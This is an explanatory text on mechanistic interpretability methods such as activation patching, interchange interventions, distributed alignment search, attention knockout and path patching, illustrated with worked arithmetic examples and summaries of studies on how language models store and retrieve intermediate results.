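A model can also store an intermediate result at the line break in a poem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A feature is a pattern in the model's states that corresponds to a recognisable concept. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

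Suppressing the feature for "rabbit" made the model write a line that ended in "habit", and adding one for "green" made the line end in "green". The state at the line break therefore held a particular word that the model needed several tokens later. We learn more about the content of the state from this experiment than from the one with commas, because the researchers chose a new value and the output changed to match it.

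### Choosing a donor that predicts a new answer

A large effect in a map doesn't show what a state contains. In the first example, restoring the state at the closing bracket could bring back the answer 20 either because the state holds the sum 5 or because it holds a 2 and a 3.

An interchange intervention narrows this down. The researcher states a hypothesis about the stored value and then picks a donor for which that hypothesis predicts a new answer, different from the answers to both original problems. Suppose the recipient is (2+3)×4 = 20, the donor is (1+6)×2 = 14, and the hypothesis is that a certain state holds the sum in brackets. If the researcher copies this state from the donor run into the recipient run, the later layers should receive a 7 instead of a 5 and multiply it by the recipient's 4:

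| Answer after patching | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| 20 | The patch had no effect on the answer |
| 14 | The donor's finished answer moved, or both its sum and its multiplier did |
| 28 | The donor's sum moved, and the recipient's multiplier stayed |
| 10 | The donor's multiplier moved, and the recipient's sum stayed |
| Another number | The patch damaged the calculation or moved something else |

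The patched position determines which of these answers can occur. The closing bracket comes before the multiplier, so the donor's state there cannot contain the 2 or the 14. At the last position, any of them can occur, but a patch in the top layers will usually give 14 because the state already contains the final answer by then.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that patching can carry over the donor's answer. It used 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and patched the state at the position where the model gives its move. With the patch after layer 25 of 28, the model chose the donor board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching. Patching from an unrelated board changed its choice in only 12 cases. Patching from the paired board after layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing.

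So by layer 25 this state contained something specific to the donor's board. But the experiment corresponds to the answer 14 in the table, because it would have had the same outcome whether the state held the board's layout or only the chosen move.

An answer of 28 would be much more informative, but it would not prove that the state holds a 7. The state at the bracket might hold the 1 and the 6 separately, and the model might add them only later, at the last position. The patch would then transfer both operands, and the model would calculate (1+6)×4 = 28. Trying more donors does not help, because transferring both operands also changes their sum to the donor's.

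To tell whether the state stores the sum or its operands, a researcher has to copy only part of the state. If one part carries only the first operand, copying it changes the recipient's calculation to (1+3)×4 and its answer to 16, which would mean that the state holds the operands. If nobody can find such a part, a stored sum is more likely, although the search may have missed it.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". Part of the model's internal state seemed to store the relation between the two words, and swapping it between runs gave the predicted answer every time. On closer analysis, this part consisted of two separate pieces, one for each word,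 so it stored the pair of words rather than their relation.

Geiger and colleagues also trained a small network with four inputs to decide whether "w equals x" has the same truth value as "y equals z". Here too the swaps always gave the predicted answer, but the researchers could not split the stored values into the separate inputs, so the comparisons really were intermediate results in this network.

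### Finding the part of a state that holds a value

One successful swap could be luck, so researchers test many pairs and report the interchange accuracy:

interchange accuracy = pairs in which the patched model gives the predicted answer / all pairs tested

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every value in a proposed algorithm means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the model as in the algorithm. Lower scores depend on the choice of pairs. In a task with yes-or-no answers, a swap may leave the predicted answer unchanged in half of the pairs, so a patch that does nothing would score 50 per cent. This is easy to avoid in arithmetic by using only pairs like the one above, where the predicted answer differs from both original answers.

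A low score may also mean that the researcher swapped the wrong part of the state. One state holds several values, which may not be stored in separate neurons. For example, suppose that two neurons at the last position together encode the sum s and the multiplier m, where the first neuron has the value s + m and the second s − m.

In the recipient, s is 5 and m is 4, so the neurons have the values (9, 1). In the donor, s is 7 and m is 2, so the values are (9, 5). Swapping the first neuron leaves the answer at 20. Swapping the second neuron, or both, gives the donor's state (9, 5) and changes the answer to 14. None of these swaps produces 28, even though the state contains the sum.

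To change only the sum, the researcher has to raise both neurons by the same amount. Raising each by 2 gives (11, 3), so s = 7, m = 4 and the answer is 28. The sum is represented along a diagonal direction in the space of the two neurons, and no single neuron represents it.

Real states have thousands of dimensions, so nobody can find the right directions by trial and error. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find them automatically:

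1. Propose an algorithm with an intermediate value, and use it to calculate the predicted answer for many pairs of donor and recipient.
2. Choose a layer and a position, and start with an arbitrary rotation of the states there. A rotation describes the same state by its values along new directions.
3. Replace the recipient's values along the first few of these directions with the donor's, rotate back, and let the model continue.
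4. Compare the output with the predicted answer and adjust the rotation to reduce the error. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure the interchange accuracy on new pairs.

If h_r is the recipient's state and h_d is the donor's, the patched state is:

h_new = h_r + P(h_d − h_r)

Here P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace, the set of directions being swapped. In the two-neuron example, the difference between the states is (0, 4). Its part along the diagonal is (2, 2), and adding this to (9, 1) gives (11, 3).

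*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version that can use any learnable, invertible function instead of a rotation. In the original method, researchers had to find the right number of directions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number along with the rotation.

DAS trains its directions to produce the predicted answers, so it can overfit the training examples. Tigges and colleagues compared it with simpler methods for finding the sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b. On reviews that followed their template, patching along the DAS direction shifted the logit difference by 110 per cent of the gap between a positive and a negative review. Patching along the difference between the average positive and average negative states, which needs no such training, shifted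 it by 74 per cent, and patching along a random direction shifted it by 0.4 per cent.

On real film reviews, these figures fell to 47 per cent for DAS and about 28 per cent for the difference of averages. With three directions instead of one, DAS did as well as before on the template but reached only 36 per cent on the real reviews, probably because the extra directions fitted features of the template. The search can also produce false positives, which are directions that change the answer by a route the model does not normally use.

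McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, made a different kind of edit, changing an item's role within a model's state. To do this, they approximated the state with an equation that ties each item to its role, such as "cats" as the subject and "dogs" as the object. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". They report that the equation also approximates the states of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in arithmetic, logic and computer code. A state built this way could easily hold two operands side by side, a possibility that an answer of 28 does not rule out.

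### When the predicted answer never appears

An interchange intervention can also fail completely, as it did in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (Zhang and Lu, 2026), which tested how models that accept images keep track of a scene. A model gets, for example, an image of a room with some chairs and a description of two successive changes, and has to give the final number of chairs. When asked separately for the initial number, Qwen3.5-9B gave it correctly in 100 of 160 problems. It still got the final number wrong in 50 of these 100, but solved all 50 once the prompt stated the initial number.

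Zhang and Lu used text-only versions of the task to look for the number that the model should hold between the two changes. In one pair, the recipient has 2 objects after the first change and then gains 3. The donor has 12 after the first change and 11 at the end. If the patched state holds the donor's number after the first change, the model should answer 12 + 3 = 15.

They tested 16 such pairs with patches after eight different layers and at three positions: the end of the first change, the end of the second, and the end of the question. None of the 384 patched runs gave the predicted answer, and only 13 changed the model's answer. The log probability of the predicted answer rose by 0.004 on average, which is indistinguishable from zero, while that of the original correct answer fell by a small but measurable 0.05.

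The 384 runs reuse the same 16 pairs at eight layers and three positions, so they are weaker evidence than 384 independent runs would be. One of the layers was the last, and all three positions come before the end of the prompt. No attention head could read a state patched there after the last layer, so 48 of the runs had to fail whatever the states contained.

The other runs still need an explanation, because the model usually solved these text problems. It may spread the number after the first change across several tokens, so patching one state would not be enough. The patch also leaves the recipient's text in place, so the last position may recalculate the answer from it. Or the model may never compute the intermediate number. If the two changes add one object and then three, it could add four to the initial number in one step.

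Zhang and Lu limit their conclusion to swaps of a single token's state. In a separate experiment with images, they tried to correct the model's wrong answers by patching in states from runs in which the prompt stated the initial number. They tested 32 combinations of layer and position, then tried the two most promising on new problems, where neither corrected any of the 17 wrong answers. To separate the remaining explanations, a researcher could patch several tokens at once, or stop the later positions from reading the original text while the patch is in place.

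## Which later tokens read a stored result, and by what route?

A patching map also gives a rough idea of when a result moves from one token to another. In the invented map for "(2+3)×4=", most of the effect moved from the closing bracket to the equals sign between layers 12 and 18. To narrow this down, a researcher patches both tokens layer by layer. A finer version of the map might look like this:

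| State restored after layer | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ")" | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 |
| "=" | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Restoring the bracket after a given layer can help only if a later layer still reads it, while restoring the equals sign can help only once information about the sum has reached it. Both effects barely change before layer 15 or after layer 20, so the information passes from the bracket to the equals sign in layers 15 to 20.

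The bracket may well still contain the sum after layer 20, because a token's state keeps what earlier layers wrote to it. Patching it there doesn't change the answer because no later head uses the sum from that position. A third token may also hold the sum along the way. If patching the bracket stopped having an effect by layer 12, and patching the equals sign had an effect only from layer 18, the sum would have to be somewhere else in between, perhaps at the 4. Researchers have to intervene on attention to find out which connections carry the sum.

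### Blocking attention between two tokens

At each position, an attention head gives a score s to every position it can draw on. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1:

w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

An attention head adds up information from the positions it attends to, in proportion to its attention weights. Attention knockout sets the score for a chosen pair of positions to minus infinity, so the weight becomes 0 and no information passes directly between them in that layer. If the answer gets worse, the later position probably needed information from the earlier one.

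A knockout also raises a head's attention weights on the positions that aren't blocked, because the weights must still sum to 1. If a head has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a researcher blocks the first position, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4, so the head takes more from those positions than it normally would.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used knockout to study how a model combines the subject and the relation in a factual question. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music", the other words express the relation, and the correct continuation is "Apple". They tested GPT-J and the 48-layer GPT-2, each on about 1,200 questions that it answered correctly.

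"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" blocked the last position from reading either the subject or the relation, using a window of layers centred on each layer in turn (nine layers in GPT-2, five in GPT-J). Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the relation had its largest effect in lower layers, where it lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent. The last position therefore seems to read the relation, which specifies what is being asked, before it reads the subject. The order was the same whether the subject came before or after the relation in the text.

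Part of these drops arises because blocking the first token of a text damages the model's answers regardless of which word it is, so that part is unrelated to subjects or relations. When Geva and colleagues left the first token open, the largest drop for the subject shrank from 60 to 40 per cent. In GPT-J, the steady drop of about 20 per cent from blocking the relation around layers 5 to 20 fell to less than 5. The two peaks remained in the same order, but the evidence for an early transfer of the relation is weaker than it appeared from the first set of figures.

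Information can also bypass a knockout, either in layers outside the window or through a third token. Blocking several layers at once reduces the first problem. In GPT-2, blocking the relation in a single layer made no noticeable difference, which suggests that the transfer is spread across several layers.

The subject's final token matters most, which fits the maps of Meng and colleagues. The model usually still produced the answer when the last position could read only that token of the subject. Blocking a set of subject tokens that included the final one lowered the answer's probability by 50 to 100 per cent.

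Geva and colleagues then asked what the last position takes from the subject. They converted each attention layer's output at the last position into scores for words, using the same transformation that the model applies to its final state. For 68.2 per cent of the questions given to GPT-2, the top-scoring word in at least one layer was the model's answer. This fell to 30.2 per cent when they blocked the subject and to 31.5 per cent when they blocked the relation.

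The same conversion, applied to the subject's state just before the transfer, ranked the answer only about 1,000th on average. The heads therefore pick out one attribute from many rather than simply copying the subject's most prominent association. Replacing the subject's state with one from a lower layer made them fail up to half the time. In GPT-2, the early MLPs supply most of these attributes. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a cross-architecture analysis from 2025, reports that early attention layers contribute more than MLPs in models based on Qwen, so the way a subject's state is built up may vary between model families.

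### Patching a single connection

Knockout blocks everything that passes between two positions in a layer. Path patching is more selective, because it changes only what one component sends to another.

A reading head has three inputs. It computes a query from the state at the reading position, and a key and a value from the state at each position it can read. The score for a position measures how well its key matches the query:

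score = (query · key) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in each of the two vectors. The value is the content the head retrieves. An earlier component can therefore influence where a head reads by changing its query or keys, or what it retrieves by changing its values.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching for this purpose. To test whether head A influences the query of a later head B, they:

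1. Run the model on the original and on a changed input, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original input again with head A's output from the changed run, and hold all other heads at their original outputs. The MLPs compute their results afresh.
3. Record the query that head B would receive in this run.
4. Run the original input once more with only this query replaced, and let everything after it respond normally.
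5. Measure how much the logit difference changes.

In step 2, holding the other heads fixed prevents head A from affecting head B through a third head, but a connection through MLPs still counts as direct. To test keys or values, they replace those instead of the query in steps 3 and 4.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to any set of paths from input to output. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to its input. Its output for the input x is:

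f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each path. It can pass through both layers, through either one alone, or around both. Suppose a researcher believes the second layer does not use the first layer's output. To test this, they replace only the first x in the formula, the one inside both functions, with the x of another input. If they are right, the output stays the same.

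To score a hypothesis, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare two changes in output:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect of changing the paths the hypothesis calls unimportant) / (effect of changing all the paths under study)

They applied this to induction heads, which continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, such a head makes "athan" more likely. In the simplest account, its query carries the current token "N", its key carries the information that "N" came just before "athan", and its value carries "athan". In a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, the three parts explained 49, 53 and 64 per cent of the effect when tested one at a time, but only 28 per cent together. When the researchers also allowed the first layer's heads to process the same tokens, the combined figure rose to 49 per cent. The simple account describes a real mechanism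 but leaves out many of the connections the heads rely on.

Testing connections one by one takes many runs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes a faster alternative called edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's importance.

### How a repeated name redirects the last token

The best-known use of path patching is Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The model scored "Mary" above "John" in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

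The model can solve the task by picking the name that appears only once. To do so, it has to compute an intermediate result, that "John" is repeated. It can compute this only from the second "John" onwards, and has to use it at the last token.

For the changed inputs, Wang and colleagues used sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. They started at the output and worked backwards, asking at each stage which heads feed the ones already found. This led them to 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups:

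| Group | Heads | Position | Reads mainly from | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | The token after the first "John" | The first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signals the repetition and where the first "John" is |
| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | The token after the first "John" | The same signal by another route |
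| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The last token | The second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | The last token | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | The last token | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | The last token | Varies | Can replace the name movers |

(The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.)

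The first round of path patching tested which heads directly affect the output and identified the three name movers, whose attention weight on "Mary" averaged 0.59. To check that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to various names. The name was among the top five output words in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over.

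To find out why the name movers read "Mary" and not "John", Wang and colleagues used path patching into the name movers' queries and identified the four S-inhibition heads. When they replaced what these four heads send to the queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads therefore change the query at the last token, and so where the name movers read from, but don't supply the answer themselves.

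Their signal might tell the name movers to avoid the word "John", or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these by patching the S-inhibition heads with outputs from specially built sentences. In some, Mary and John swapped places in the first clause, so the position signal pointed to the wrong name. In others, the names were unrelated to the original ones, or the repeated name was "Mary". The average logit differences were:

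| Signal about the name | Position signal correct | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With the position reversed, the model preferred "John" even when the signal about the name was correct. A simple formula fits all six results with an average error of 7 per cent of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

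Position is coded as 1 if correct and −1 if reversed. Name is coded the same way, except that an unrelated name counts as 0. Position matters more than twice as much as name, and the two effects are roughly additive. The signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John", since adding text at the beginning of the sentence made no difference.

The S-inhibition heads get this signal from the second "John". Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads, which write there, with outputs from sentences where the position was different. This caused at least 88 per cent of the drop seen when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the names but keeping the positions caused less than 8 per cent. So the state at the second "John" holds a pointer to the first. The S-inhibition heads pass this pointer on to the last token, where the name movers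 use it to skip that position. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring a duplicate-token head alone in a corrupted run has almost no effect, because its effect depends on other heads being active.

When Wang and colleagues replaced all heads outside the circuit with their average outputs, the model kept 87 per cent of its logit difference. They also used the circuit to predict that the model, if it relies on spotting a repeated name, would struggle when both names are repeated. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the model preferred "John" rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the inserted sentence named John instead, the share was only 0.4 per cent. As they point out, someone could have devised this test without knowing the circuit. The result supports the role of repetition but does not test the individual heads.

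### Two-step questions and the order of events

The timing of a transfer matters most when the model needs one result to compute the next. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first find the performer, John Lennon, and then his wife, Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied such questions in six models. It excluded questions that a model could answer without one of the parts, for example if it also gave "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of Imagine is".

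To see when each name appears, they copied states into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe whatever is in a certain position. They counted a name as present if the model produced it in one of three attempts. In correctly answered questions, they found Lennon at the end of "Imagine" in 46 to 75 per cent of cases, and Ono at the last token in 71 to 86 per cent. The table gives the average layer at which each name first appeared. The wrongly answered questions are ones where the model knew both facts separately:

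| Model (layers) | Lennon, right / wrong answers | Ono, right / wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

In every model, the first result appears at least a few layers before the second. This suggests that the model finds Lennon at "Imagine", passes the result to the last token, and looks up the spouse there. But decoding with another prompt, like probing, can recover a name that the model doesn't use. Lennon's name also appears at the last token, and in three of the six models it appears there slightly later on average than the answer. These averages cover different sets of questions, so they neither confirm nor rule out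 the proposed order.

Biran and colleagues therefore also stopped the last token from reading the end of "Imagine" in windows of seven layers. They combined this with two decoding methods and found signs of a transfer in 78 to 97 per cent of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. A question counts towards this figure if any of the three methods detected such a sign, so the figure does not show how often the knockout alone changed the answer.

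They suspected that models fail when they find the first of the two names too late, because the higher layers might lack the facts needed for the second step, even though lower layers have them. In the table, Lennon's name appears later in failures than in successes for four models, though by only 0.2 layers in one of them. It appears slightly earlier in failures for the other two.

Biran and colleagues tested the idea more directly by taking a state from a higher layer and putting it back into the same position of the same prompt at a lower layer, so that it went through the layers in between a second time. This method, which they call back-patching, corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. In the LLaMA models, it worked better at the last token than at "Imagine".

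A question counted as corrected if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations, and some may succeed by luck. A comparison with random changes of a similar size would help to estimate how many. However, the best combinations at the last token mostly moved states from high layers to low ones, as one would expect if the model needed more layers to finish the second step.

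Swapping the intermediate result gives stronger evidence that models use it. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Google's Gemma-2-27B lists such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,". The answer is "Ottawa", the capital of Oshawa's country, but the list never names a country. The donor list, which supplied the replacement country, paired universities with their countries' calling codes. If the donor list ended with a Swiss university and the recipient list with an English city, transferring only the country should produce "Bern", which is correct for neither list.

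Patching the output of two neighbouring heads in layer 24 at the last token made the predicted capital the top answer in more than 40 per cent of cases, and put it among the top ten in at least 73 per cent. Before the patch, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The two heads therefore carry the country in a form that later layers can combine with a different question. The experiment does not show whether the heads compute the country or copy it from the city's name, where an earlier layer may already have stored it. A smaller, 2-billion-parameter version of the model had only a weak and noisy form of this mechanism.

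Lindsey and colleagues did a similar experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Here too, they changed only the intermediate result, and the model carried out the second step on the new value.

### Two layers of transfer in mental arithmetic

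Arithmetic doesn't necessarily follow the same pattern as factual questions. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) looked for the least communication between tokens that still lets Llama-3-8B solve problems such as "42 + 20 − 15 =" without writing out steps. Each number was between 0 and 100 and took up one token. The model solved 99.4 per cent of problems of the form A + B + C.

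The researchers removed communication between tokens in three stages. First, they made the tokens "wait" by replacing the state at each token, after a chosen layer, with its average over many other problems that had the same token in the same place. The state at a 20 in second place, for example, still represented a 20 in an addition problem but no longer contained anything about the other two numbers. The model still performed well when the tokens waited through the first 15 layers, but performance collapsed when they waited through 16.

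In the second stage, they let the model continue from there but allowed only the last token to read the others. Every other token could read only itself and a special token that marks the start of the text. This made no difference to performance. In the third stage, they restricted the last token in the same way in all but a few layers. Letting it read the others in just two layers, the 16th and 17th of 32, was enough for the model to solve 99.5 per cent of the A + B + C problems it had solved before.

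This shows that the model does not need to compute A + B at an early token and add C later. In the restricted version, no token before the last can receive information about the other numbers, so the whole calculation must take place at the last token. The intact model might still compute partial sums, even though it can do without them.

Mamidanna and colleagues also tested the intact model. They stopped the last token from reading anything but itself and the start token, in one layer at a time. Blocking the 16th layer caused a large drop in every task, and blocking the 17th did so in all but two tasks. The same two layers therefore matter even when the model can use the others. For A − B + C and A − B − C, the 14th layer mattered too, although the restricted version solves A − B − C without using that layer for transfer.

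Removing 59 of the 64 heads in the two transfer layers left accuracy on A + B + C at 95.5 per cent. Of the remaining five heads, one reads mainly A, one mainly B and one mainly C. The researchers saw very similar attention patterns in the intact model, which makes it more likely that the numbers arrive separately there too, as Stolfo and colleagues describe.

The result holds for a narrow range of problems:

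| Task | Model | Share of solved problems that the restricted version also solves |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | Llama-3-8B | 99.5% |
| A − B + C | Llama-3-8B | 31.2% |
| A − B + C | Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% |
| A × B | Llama-3-8B | 71.0% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | Llama-3-8B | 100% |
| Word problem about cookies, addition | Llama-3-8B | 0.5% |
| Python program, addition | Llama-3-8B | 0.1% |

The figure for A − B + C in Llama-3-8B may be low because the intact model solves fewer than 30 per cent of these problems. The failures on word problems and programs are more informative, because the intact model solves nearly all of these tasks. For them, the model needs some exchange of information between earlier tokens, perhaps to work out who has which cookies. In the older models GPT-J and Pythia, transfer took seven or eight layers, and the restricted versions kept only 62 to 65 per cent of the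 correct answers for A + B.

The method of waiting also matters. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four alternatives, such as copying a token's embedding straight to the 16th layer or averaging over random text, and none of the resulting models solved any problems. They failed because the replacement states were too different from those the later layers normally receive. Had Mamidanna and colleagues tried only these alternatives, they would probably have concluded instead that the tokens need to communicate from the beginning.

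### Why attention weights are not enough

It would be much cheaper to skip the interventions and look at the attention weights, which the model computes anyway. In the arithmetic example, they point to the right tokens. But the amount that a head takes from a token is the weight multiplied by what the head extracts there:

output of the head = Σ_j w_j × (what the head extracts from the state at position j)

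An attention weight of 0.9 on a token from which the head extracts almost nothing has less effect than a weight of 0.1 on one from which it extracts a lot. Even a large contribution may make no difference if later layers don't use it.

Attention weights can be misleading, as the heads in the indirect-object circuit show. The name movers and the negative name movers both read mainly from "Mary", but the name movers raise her score and the negative name movers lower it. The S-inhibition heads pick up the position of the first "John" from the second "John", where their attention weight averages 0.51. They don't read the first "John" directly, so their weights show only the last step of the information's route.

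The first token of a text often receives the largest attention weight. If every text begins with the same start token, the state there is the same for every problem, so it can't pass on a number or a name from the problem. Models seem to use the first token to hold weight that a head doesn't need elsewhere.

Yet blocking attention to the start token severely impaired Llama-3-8B's arithmetic, which is why Mamidanna and colleagues always left it open. The side effect of knockout described earlier can explain this. If a head has a weight of 0.9 on the start token and 0.1 on a number, blocking the start token raises the weight on the number to 1, which multiplies the number's contribution to the head's output by ten. A knockout can therefore also have a large effect when no information moves from the blocked token. Leaving the first token open, as Geva and colleagues did in their second test,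 avoids this error.

Two heads in Llama-3-8B, in the 27th and 29th layers, show the opposite case. Their outputs at the last token consistently favour the right answer, although they attend mostly to the start token. In the restricted version of the model, the only other token they can read in those layers is the last token itself. The answer must therefore come from the small attention weight on the last token's own state, so these heads do not move information from one token to another.

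## How does the reading token find the right stored result?

A text can contain several results of the same kind. After "The apple is in box A, the pear is in box B. Box B contains", the model has to retrieve the pear, not the apple. Attention matches queries with keys, so the state at "pear" needs both a value to retrieve and an address for the query to match.

The model could match "pear" to "B" by order, because the state at "pear" can record that the pear is the second fruit and the state at "B" can record that this is the second box. The state at "pear" cannot contain the letter B, because "box B" comes later in the text. To use the letter as the address, the model could copy "pear" forward to the token "B" and read it from there.

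### Labels that tie two words together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, argue that models usually attach the same abstract label, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair. Their main task uses short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about one person's city. They propose that the state at each country is a sum:

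state at the country = vector for the country + vector for the label

The state at each name has the same form. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the label at "Bob" and retrieves the country whose label matches.

Researchers tested LLaMA-30B by patching one token's states at all layers while holding the rest of the context fixed. When they replaced the states of the first country, which the text linked to Alice, with those of the first country in another text, the model assigned the new country to Alice. They then changed the position information so that the states at the two names swapped positions, which made almost no difference to the answers. The label that links a name to its country is therefore part of the state and does not depend on the state's position when the model reads the question.

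The most direct test changes the labels and leaves the countries alone. Over 500 samples, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the states at the second and the first country. The countries themselves cancel out in this average, which leaves the difference between the labels. Adding it to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's exchanges the two labels. The table gives the accuracy measured against the original pairs, after a correction for answers that the model favours whatever the question:

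| Labels exchanged between | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The two countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The two names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both countries and names | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With two pairs, an accuracy near zero means the model almost always gave the other person's city. In the last row, two edits that each reverse the answers cancel out when combined, so the edits are not simply damaging the states. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

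Labels from one task also work in another. In texts with three names and countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original labels with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 88 per cent with the task's own labels, 80 per cent with labels from a task about fruits, 71 per cent with labels from one about coloured shapes, and only 47 per cent with labels from short biographies. Chance was 33 per cent.

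The edits worked more reliably in larger models of the Pythia and LLaMA families. One question-answering task was an exception, because the model tied the two items together directly, without a label.

### Separating the address from the value

Exchanging labels requires an estimate of the label vectors. With a well-chosen donor, a researcher can distinguish an address from a value by patching whole states. Suppose the recipient has three boxes: "The apple is in box A, the pear is in box B, the fig is in box C. Box B contains". The donor is "The plum is in box C, the lime is in box A, the date is in box B. Box C contains", and its answer is "plum". Patching the last token's state from the donor into the recipient can then give four different answers:

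| Answer after patching | What the patch changed |
|---|---|
| pear | Nothing that affects the answer |
| plum | The value |
| apple | An address based on order ("the first fruit") |
| fig | An address based on the letter ("box C") |

"Apple" and "fig" are wrong answers for both texts, so a patch that only copied the donor's answer could not produce them. The result may also depend on the layer. If the last token first receives an address and later uses it to fetch the fruit, patches in lower layers should give "apple" or "fig", and patches in higher layers should give "plum".

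### How a lookback works

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports this sequence in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In the paper's stories, two people each fill an opaque container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, and should answer "unknown" if that person didn't see it being filled.

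The reading token finds the stored result through a mechanism called a lookback. The model copies the same piece of information to the storing token, where it serves as an address alongside the result, and to the reading token, where it serves as a pointer. An attention head turns the pointer into its query and the address into a key. Because the query and key match, the head attends to the storing token and retrieves the result.

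For a question about Carla and the cup, the proposed steps are:

1. The model marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It copies the order numbers of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they form an address. The drink comes last in its sentence, so this information can reach it. The value stored there is coffee's own order number, "second drink".
3. When the question arrives, the model copies the order numbers of Carla and the cup to the last token as a pointer.
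4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and attention fetches "second drink".
5. This order number now serves as a pointer itself. It matches coffee's order number at the same token, and attention fetches the word "coffee".

The model looks up the order number first and the word second. Prakash and colleagues suggest that such a system is useful because the model has no information about which question will follow when it processes the story. It can store addresses beside anything that may matter later and build the pointer once the question appears.

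To test the last step, they used a donor prompt in which Carla and her cup came first and both drinks were new, so that the right answer was "tea". They patched the donor's state at the colon, where the model gives its answer, into the recipient. In layers 34 to 52, this changed the recipient's answer from "coffee" to "beer", the first drink in the recipient's own prompt. After layer 56, it changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 pairs. The last token therefore holds an address up to layer 52, and attention fetches the drink between layers 52 and 56.

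The earlier steps required different donors:

| States patched | How the donor differs | Recipient's answer | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both drinks | Same words, sentences in the opposite order | Changes to "beer" | 33–38 |
| People and containers, with the drinks' states held fixed | People and containers in the opposite order, new drinks | Changes to "beer" | 20–34 |
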